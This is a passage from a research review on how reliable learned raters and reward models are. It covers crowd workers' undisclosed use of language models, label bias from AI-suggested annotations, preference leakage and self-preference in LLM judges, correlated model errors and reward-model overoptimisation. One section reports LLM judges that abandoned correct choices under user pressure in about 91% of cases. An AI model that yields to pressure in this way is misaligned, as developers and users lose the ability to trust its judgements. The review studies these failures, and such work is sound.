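The people who rated collaborative notes were also unusual. They had given an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes, and their viewpoints were more polarised. Suggestions from the most partisan contributors were associated with gains 0.034 points smaller, and suggestions from the more active half of contributors with gains 0.037 points larger.

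Comparing two versions of a note is useful for training a learned rater because the post is the same and only the text differs, but these uncertainties can give the worse version the higher score. If each score has a standard error of 0.10 and a revision really improves the note by 0.08 points, the better version will get the higher score only about 71% of the time. The other 29% of such pairs would train the rater to prefer the worse text.

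### Why so few became Helpful

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. De and colleagues don't make clear whether the 1.8% refers to versions or posts. It could mean that about 190 of the 10,600 posts got a Helpful collaborative note, or that about 345 versions were Helpful, on at most 3.3% of the posts. Either way, collaborative notes did much worse than the other two kinds, even though many of them had several attempts.

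De and colleagues see the lack of ratings as a major cause. The median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, less than half as many as the median AI-written note. They suspect that some people don't want to help improve AI-written notes, and that others feel they are expected to write a suggestion.

A note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, so at least half of the collaborative notes had no realistic chance. Having few ratings also pulls their scores towards zero. Revision makes the shortage worse because X treats each version as a new note with no ratings. If six people rate the first version and six others rate the second, neither version reaches ten ratings, whereas a single unrevised note would have received all twelve.

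This probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. If a quarter of collaborative notes had enough ratings, about 7% of that quarter would have become Helpful, still below Miller and colleagues' comparable figure of 10.4% for human-written notes. AI-written notes also outperform human-written ones despite having fewer ratings, so the number of ratings can't be the only factor.

De and colleagues suggest reducing the shortage of ratings by carrying them over from one version of a note to the next. X could measure how far opinion had shifted among people who rated both versions and use that to adjust the older ratings. This would work well if those people were typical of everyone who rated the first version. If they came back mainly because X had adopted their suggestions, the adjustment would make the older ratings too favorable.

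The choice of posts may also contribute to the gap. X's Community Writer skips posts that its model predicts are unlikely to get a Helpful note, whereas a request from one top writer is enough to start a collaborative note. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind of note, perhaps because few contributors saw the post or because it was hard to check. When a collaborative note became Helpful, it was the post's only Helpful note 65.9% of the time, which amounts to at most about 230 posts in three months.

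## Human labels made with a model's help: crowd workers and assisted annotators

The contributors who rate notes on X are volunteers, but many other learned raters get their targets from crowd workers, who are paid a fixed fee per small online task and so earn more per hour if they finish faster. A language model can answer for them in seconds. If they use one without disclosing it, developers get a model's judgement after paying for a human's. Some developers openly show annotators a model's suggested label and ask them to check it.

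### An estimate from 2023

Half a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure undisclosed use of language models on the crowd platform Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). They paid workers $1 to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words, and received 46 different summaries from 44 people.

General-purpose detectors did badly on such texts. GPTZero identified only 6 of 10 summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. They used the original abstracts and 128 summaries from a 2019 study of the same task as human examples, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the task's instructions as machine examples. The classifier was 99% accurate on new summaries, and 97% accurate when the abstracts were also new.

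The classifier marked 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at 98%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% and 20% to 45%. Keystroke records offered a partial check. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked none of them as machine-written at the 98% threshold. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one in five human-written summaries would still flag none of these five about a third of the time.

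The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it came from a task that was slow for people and easy for ChatGPT. A worker who only has to click on the better of two responses saves less time by asking a model, although reading two long responses also takes effort.

### Undisclosed use since then

More recent measurements of AI use vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on MTurk. The MTurk figure may partly reflect a few people with many accounts, since 40.8% of participants there had closely related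 internet addresses.

Xu and Malkin had no record of which participants had used a model, so they couldn't calculate an error rate. For comparison, two people read the answers and identified participants they suspected of using one. The behavioural rules and self-reports had also flagged 80% of those participants.

Countermeasures had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none were flagged for using it. But only four of 50 were flagged without the request, so the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce AI use to somewhere above 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

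In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This is an upper bound on language model use, because people also copy text for other reasons. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added checks for bots, 4.7% tried to copy or paste. A few participants who had passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

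Researchers often rely on weaker signals. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, including 38 who used it to train machine-learning models. Forty-four had noticed model-written answers, most often because of their style or because workers finished unusually fast. Speed is a doubtful clue, since Xu and Malkin's suspected model users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

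AI agents that complete whole tasks are a different problem from workers who ask a chatbot for help. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for such agents among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere, but the detected responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. In a test described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by humans. But Prolific built the detector and funded the study, and outside researchers can't test it.

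*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, using different tests. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If every agent fails the tests and people online fail as often as people tested in person, agents made up about 4% to 40% of participants. People at home may be more distracted and fail more often, which would make the agents' share lower.

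A detector's advertised accuracy also depends on how common AI use is. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks beta* reports that its check on free text has a false-positive rate of 0.6% and that 98.7% of the answers it flags are AI-generated. If only 2% of answers were AI-generated, a detector with the same false-positive rate would be correct on 77% of the answers it flagged, even if it caught every AI-generated one.

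Most of these methods need written answers, but learned raters are usually trained on clicks. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of nine AI agents in which free text distinguished the agents from people far better than their ratings or their behaviour on the page did.

Crowd workers who secretly use a model could raise the average accuracy of crowd labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and 165 crowd workers with the human coders of published studies. The models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and the crowd workers agreed with the coders less. But workers who use similar models will make similar mistakes, and the developer will count their agreement as independent evidence.

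### Annotators who see a suggested label

When developers offer a model's help openly, they at least know which labels it may have influenced. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strong that influence is. They recruited 410 annotators to mark themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without the model's help. The others saw GPT-4's choices as a list of suggested tags, as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form.

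The group that worked alone chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. The groups that saw the suggestions chose 81–87% of them, and telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce this. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19 when annotators saw the plain list. A learned rater trained on the labels made with that list would learn that the theme was almost five times as common as it was in the unassisted labels.

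The suggestions didn't save time, but they made annotators more confident. Annotators didn't fail comprehension checks significantly more often with them, so they probably hadn't stopped reading. The assisted labels were much closer to GPT-4's, but the experiment can't establish whether they were better or worse, because the themes are a matter of interpretation.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures from company reports, a task with correct answers. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's suggestion, but they had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by applying the task's definitions.

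These results matter for training because checking removes some kinds of error more reliably than others. If a model regularly misapplies a definition, people will correct its typos but leave most of the misapplied definitions in the data. The same mistake will then appear often enough for a rater trained on that data to learn it as a rule.

Some obvious remedies had little effect on accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve it. Participants who had to enter the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to reject it, presumably to avoid the extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. People with a negative attitude to AI were more accurate because they overlooked fewer errors. Every participant saw suggestions,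 so the study can't show whether people would have done better without them.

### When help improves the labels

A model's help can improve labels if people label the cases where the model is weak and see its evidence instead of its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

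The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They kept its verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so combining the two raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. This implies raters were right about 85% of the time on the 280 difficult sentences. Displays that included the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict made raters rely on it too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, and some of the other displays became harmful, so a developer would have to repeat the test periodically.

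Another way to limit the model's influence is to ask for the person's own label first. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), who inferred facts about speakers from short texts, saw the model's label only after making an initial judgement. The model still helped by finding cases they had missed, such as an Italian speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian. This method takes as much human time as unaided labelling, but it gives the developer an independent label and a record of when annotators changed their labels after seeing the model's.

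### Whether people notice a swapped preference

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators notice when a stored label doesn't match what they thought. It adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that one's own choice has been replaced. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After 10 of their choices, the page showed them a single response, presented as the one they had selected, and they had to explain the choice. In four of those 10 cases, it was the response they had rejected.

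Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 cases, so 91% went unnoticed by this measure. In 42 cases, the explanation fitted the swapped response. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet.

The 91% probably overstates how easily people adopt a choice that isn't theirs. In 69 cases, the explanation fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, so the participant may have recalled their original reasons and hardly looked at the page. The other 71 explanations were too vague to match to either response. Language models did the initial coding, which counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly mentioned it.

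The experiment implies that asking people to explain or confirm a stored label will catch few mistakes in how it was recorded. Asking them about a label that a model filled in for them might catch few mistakes too. The experiment doesn't establish that 91% of preference labels are unreliable, because nobody swaps responses in ordinary data collection.

LLM judges had a different weakness, which was yielding to pressure. Wu first told fifteen models, falsely but without pressure, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake, and the rest accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But when the user called the rejected response much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time.

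### How swapped labels affect a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of 160,800 human comparisons and trained reward models on them. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. Wu measured the damage partly by the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one. With DeBERTa (86 million parameters), the margin halved when 16.3% of the training labels were swapped. With Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), it halved at 32.6%.

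Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, changed much less at first. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half swapped, the labels contained no information about people's preferences, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to roughly chance.

The Bradley-Terry model helps to explain the difference. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the labels is swapped at random. The training data will then show A winning with probability

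$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $p$ is 88% (a lead of 2 points) and 20% of labels are swapped, $p'$ is 73% (a lead of about 1 point). A still wins, and pairwise accuracy depends only on the winner. As long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped, enough data would still give the right order.

Label noise would leave the reward model's choices unchanged if it only shrank every lead in proportion, but real training data is limited, so noise also changes the order of some responses. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because it reflects the net change, so about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The swapped labels may not have caused all of these changes, since some would probably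 occur between any two training runs.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and scored each pick with the model trained on clean labels. The gain over a random response shrank as more labels were swapped, and was practically zero at 50%. The damaged models' own scores still rose with the number of responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement.

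Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is a concern for suggested labels, because people may well be most willing to accept a model's suggestion when they find a comparison difficult.

### How model labels inflate measured agreement

Wu kept the test labels unchanged, so at least some of the damage showed up as lower accuracy. Developers who use the same crowd workers for training and test labels don't have this advantage. If a share $\lambda$ of the test labels really comes from a model, the learned rater's measured agreement is

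$$A = (1-\lambda)\,a_h + \lambda\,a_m,$$

where $a_h$ is its agreement with labels from people and $a_m$ is its agreement with labels from the model. Suppose that 40% of the labels come from a model, and that the learned rater agrees with people 75% of the time and with the model 90% of the time. The test will show $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.81$, or 81% agreement, which is 6 points too high.

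Random labels have the opposite effect. If the same 40% of workers had clicked at random between two responses, the learned rater would agree with them half the time and measured agreement would be 65%. The developer might look for the cause of such a disappointing result, but would have no reason to investigate the good result that model labels produce.

They can also make a worse learned rater look better. Suppose further training on the same mixture raises agreement with the model's labels to 97% and lowers agreement with people to 72%. Measured agreement rises from 81% to 82%, so the developer keeps the new version.

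Extra labels also reduce the effect of random errors, but not of shared ones. If five people label an item independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five copy the same model, which is also right 70% of the time, their vote is unanimous but still right only 70% of the time. Similarly, more data helps a learned rater average out random errors, but makes it reproduce shared errors more exactly.

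Schroeder and colleagues found a large inflation of this kind. The same GPT-4 labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against annotators who had worked alone and 0.79 when measured against annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Part of that increase could be real if the suggestions corrected annotators' mistakes.

Testing a different model from the one that helped the annotators may not remove the problem. Llama 3.1 70B's labels scored 0.44 against the unaided annotators but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so a test based on labels copied from GPT-4 would have inflated Llama's score too.

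Developers can rearrange the formula to estimate the learned rater's agreement with people, but only if they know what share of the labels came from a model. If measured agreement is 81% and agreement with the model is 90%, the learned rater agrees with people 80% of the time when 8% of the labels are the model's, but only 45% when 80% are. Xu and Malkin's estimates for Prolific and MTurk are about as far apart as those two shares, so developers may need a set of labels that they know people made unaided.

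## Preference data labelled by people and models together

People working without help from models label too slowly to build the largest preference datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40 million comparisons assembled at the company Skywork AI. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. At that pace, they would have needed about 300 years to label all the comparisons.

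The cheapest alternative is to have a model label all the preference data. GPT-4, for example, scored the answers to about 64,000 prompts in the public dataset UltraFeedback. Developers can also keep a model's labels where it is confident and send the rest to people, as Google DeepMind did in its test of sentence accuracy. Or a model can propose every label for people to correct.

How people and models divide the labelling determines which mistakes reach the learned rater. If a model labels everything, all its mistakes do. If people label only the cases the model is uncertain about, its confident mistakes remain. If people correct the model's labels, the mistakes they fail to notice remain.

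### How Skywork divided the work

Skywork combined these recipes, taking its comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the comparisons contain prompts or responses that language models wrote.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and controversial the preference was, and which qualities a user would want. They also wrote a guideline for judging the pair. Annotators used these notes, which they could edit, to label part of the data. They could consult search engines and language models, but couldn't let a model decide the label. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels. They say that fewer than 500,000 pairs were fully checked, but nine months at the stated pace would give closer to 100,000.

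Language models supplied further labels, called silver. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for unlabelled pairs similar to those it predicted wrongly or with low confidence. For each gold pair, the team retrieved eight similar pairs if the reward model gave the annotators' choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, if $p$ was higher. For example, they retrieved four pairs when $p$ was 0.6 and one when it was 0.9.

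Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team merged each model's repeated answers, then merged the answers across models. The team ran this cycle eight times.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. The team trained another reward model on gold labels alone. A pair kept its original label if this gold model and either the first reward model or the language models agreed with it. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

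Human guidance seems to have mattered a great deal. On an early version of the data, reward models trained after eight cycles averaged 79.0 points on a set of benchmarks, compared with 74.2 without human guidance and 72.2 without any filtering. In a separate experiment, however, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by only 0.4 points. The improvement was 1.1 points when they also had model-written notes, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well.

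Most of the benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels, so these gains could partly reflect closer agreement with other models. Liu and colleagues therefore compared their reward models' judgements with people's on an internal test set. The main 8-billion-parameter version agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

### What agreement with the gold labels can prove

To compare four labelling methods, the team relabelled the gold pairs with each one and counted how often it matched the original human label.

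| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Annotators made the gold labels with model-written guidelines and model tools, so the labels aren't an independent standard for judging whether guided models label better than people. For many objective pairs, a model had judged each response correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. The people in the second row had to reproduce the annotators' verdicts without the model tools.

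Suppose 90% of the gold labels on objective pairs are right. A method that matches 93% of the labels could then be right on anywhere from 83% to 97% of pairs, depending on whether its mismatches fall where the labels are right or wrong. People who match 81% could be right on 71% to 91%. These ranges overlap, so unaided people might still be the more accurate annotators.

Subjective pairs may have no right answer to match. The 84% means that guided models apply the annotators' criteria more consistently than unaided people do. A developer wants this only if the criteria are good.

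The table is better evidence that guidance works on the models, since their agreement with the same labels rose from 75% to 93%. Even that rise may be somewhat overstated, because the retrieved examples also come from the gold set. The team removed exact duplicates, but two pairs with the same prompt and different responses could both remain, and the label of one might reveal the label of the other.

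People later checked samples from the automatic second stage and agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. When the team filtered with its older reward models instead, agreement was 69–72% for kept labels and 57–61% for reversed ones. The new filter is clearly better, but if the 86% rate holds for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with the labels on about 3.6 million of them.

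Some of those disputes will be matters of taste. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preset guidelines may miss minority preferences.

### When cleaning helps

Developers also use models to clean human labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, which contain a mixture of human and model labels. One method had GPT-4o score both responses and treated a label as unreliable if the rejected response scored higher. Another used the majority vote of six public reward models to decide whether a label was unreliable. Unreliable pairs were then either removed or flipped, so that the rejected response became the chosen one.

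Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on each version of the data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning then scored the trained models' responses:

| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, remove | GPT-4o, flip | Committee, remove | Committee, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
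| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.11 | 5.77 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 5.75 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 5.30 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the rejected pairs raised the score in seven of eight cases, and flipping their labels lowered it in seven of eight. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Neither ranking of the responses to such a prompt is worth learning. Flipping also makes correct labels wrong.

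The gains depended on the training method. When Yeh and Li replaced DPO with a related algorithm, CPO, removal by committee lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31.

Models also did nearly all the grading. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on only 50 examples. They chose the committee from the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard of reward models, where Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 shared a base model or very similar training data. The reward model that scored the results comes from the same family. Some of the committee's success may therefore come from removing labels that would also have conflicted with the scoring model's ratings.

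Nobody knows which of the removed labels were mistakes, as Yeh and Li point out. This matters most where people really disagree. If 70 of 100 people prefer a short answer and 30 a long one, the Bradley-Terry model scores the short answer 0.85 points higher. A judge that always picks short answers will mark the 30 labels for the long answer as unreliable. If the developer removes half of them, the gap grows to 1.54 points. If the developer removes all 30, the remaining labels are unanimous, and only regularisation or the end of training stops the gap from growing. Flipping the labels instead of removing them also widens the gap, and it counts the 30 people as supporters of the short answer.

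Pairwise accuracy wouldn't show the loss, because the short answer was already ahead. A developer could ask some of the 30 people to choose again without showing them their earlier choice. Those who made a mistake will often switch, while those who like long answers will mostly choose the same one again.

### How much of the data is noise

Published noise estimates have the same problem. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* to flag labels that conflict with the confident predictions of a classifier trained on the data. They call the share of flagged labels the estimated noise ratio, but no person checked whether those labels were wrong.

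By this definition, the noise was 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF (the Anthropic dataset above) and 47.77% in SHP, a collection of human preferences. The SHP figure does not mean that almost half of the people whose preferences it includes chose the worse response.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the labels were set up. Pan and colleagues treat responses separately instead of in pairs. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training comparisons, which suggests that each response carried its own label, "chosen" or "rejected". An excellent response that lost to a slightly better one would then look mislabelled, even though the person chose correctly. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have scores for individual responses, so they don't have this problem.

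The method also can't detect consistent mistakes, because a classifier trained on GPT-4's scores will learn them rather than flag them. UltraFeedback's low figure therefore shows only that GPT-4's labels are predictable.

### Preference leakage

Model labels cause a different problem when the same model, or a related one, later judges the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to describe a judge favouring a model because that model was trained on data from the judge or a related model.

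They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. Each of the three teachers then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks. Let $W_{\text{own}}$ be a student's win rate when its own teacher judges, $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate when the opponent's teacher judges, and $\bar{W}$ the average of the two. The preference leakage score is the average over both students of

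$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}.$$

If each student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, the score is 24%. Better writing can't easily explain this result, because both teachers judge the same responses.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased despite their near-zero score, because the score only compares judges with each other and any preference the two share cancels out.

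Li and colleagues varied the relationship between teacher and judge for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The score stayed at about 20% when the teacher was a model trained on the judge's output. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a close sibling of the teacher, and to 2.8% when the judge was an older member of the same family. The score also rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data.

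The most useful result for mixed labelling is that, in this experiment, the teacher model passed on much less of its preferences through labels than through answers it wrote itself. The score was 23.6% for students that imitated the teacher's answers, but 5.2% for students trained through DPO on the teacher's choices between two existing responses.

The judges couldn't recognise their students' writing much better than chance, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later run, rewriting the responses to neutralise their style reduced the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the Llama and Gemini score only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Style is therefore part of the explanation, but something else must contribute.

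The team also compared GPT-4's choices with human labels on pairs that included a response from one of its student models. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the other model. Telling GPT-4 about the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

### Does a judge prefer its own text because it is better?

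Self-preference is the simpler case, in which a judge favours text it wrote itself. Early studies counted how often a model chose its own answers, but a strong model's answers are often the best, so it should often choose them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement of each answer's quality from the judge's score, and counts only the excess as bias.

Even this may count a judge's incompetence as self-preference. If a model gets a question wrong, it will probably also struggle to judge other answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer almost at random. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer.

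Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the self-preference measured by the earlier method disappeared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. For Qwen 2.5 72B the figures were 62.0% and 19.3 points, so real self-preference remains in some models, often the larger ones. On open-ended tasks, other models determined which answer was inferior, so those results are less certain.

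The correction settles whether the judge favours its own answers, but its labels are still a concern for developers who train on them, because Llama chose wrong answers about a third of the time, regardless of who had written them.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank that outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Showing or hiding which model had written an answer changed the bias by only about 8%, and removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken it. A judge may favour its own answer without recognising it, simply because it agrees with medical claims it would make again.

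### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a judge from a different company avoids literal self-preference, but not shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But accurate models also made similar mistakes when they had nothing obvious in common, so more accurate models won't necessarily make more independent mistakes.

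Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own answer was wrong.

Language models' errors are also correlated on tasks other than multiple choice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

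Shared mistakes reduce the value of voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, on items that 100 people had labelled. The number of independent votes to which $k$ judges amount is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, it comes to 2.18. However many such judges a developer adds, the number can't exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

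The panel matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and its best member did so on 71.8%. In a simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People disagreed about many of the items, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake by the model. However, Kohli found about two effective votes on RewardBench's preference pairs as well.

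Other tests also found no clear advantage in combining models over using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% at least one model was right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that juries had no clear advantage over their best member on any of seven sets of graded answers.

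Yeh and Li's committee doesn't contradict this, because although it did better than GPT-4o, they didn't compare it with its own best member. A committee can also help find doubtful pairs, since a split vote is a warning even if a unanimous one is weak evidence. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and differed from the human majority on 9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong, so a developer who treats agreement among Kohli's judges as nine separate opinions will be too quick to delete a human label that contradicts them.

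## Training text against a learned rater: when the score and human judgement part

If several judges share a mistake, it appears in the labels for a fixed set of texts only as often as those texts trigger it. The mistake becomes more frequent once a developer uses the score to decide what a language model writes. A learned rater that is wrong about one typical text in a hundred can be wrong about most of the texts chosen using its scores.

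### Why selection finds the rater's mistakes

A text can get a high score by being good or by being overrated, and the highest-scoring texts tend to be both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Let $X$ be people's judgement of a text and $Z$ the learned rater's error, so that the score is $X + Z$. If the two are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero, texts with a score of $s$ have an average quality of

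$$E[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the variance of the rater's error is a quarter of the variance in quality, 80% of a text's score advantage reflects better quality. Texts that score 1 point above average are then 0.8 points better on average, and texts that score 3 points above average are 2.4 points better. In this simple case, stronger selection always improves the average quality of the chosen texts, but it also increases the average overrating, from 0.2 points to 0.6.

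Quality can fall if the rater's errors are rare and large. Suppose that one draft in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 3 drafts will choose a worthless one 0.3% of the time. This rises to 9.5% with 100 drafts and 63% with 1,000. A test on 200 typical drafts would probably include none of these worthless drafts, so the learned rater would look excellent.

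Quality can also fall when a pattern from the training data stops holding. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. Optimising against it keeps lengthening answers past the point where extra words help. The researchers had seen very long answers in other experiments, even where people would have preferred short ones.

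### A reward model in place of people

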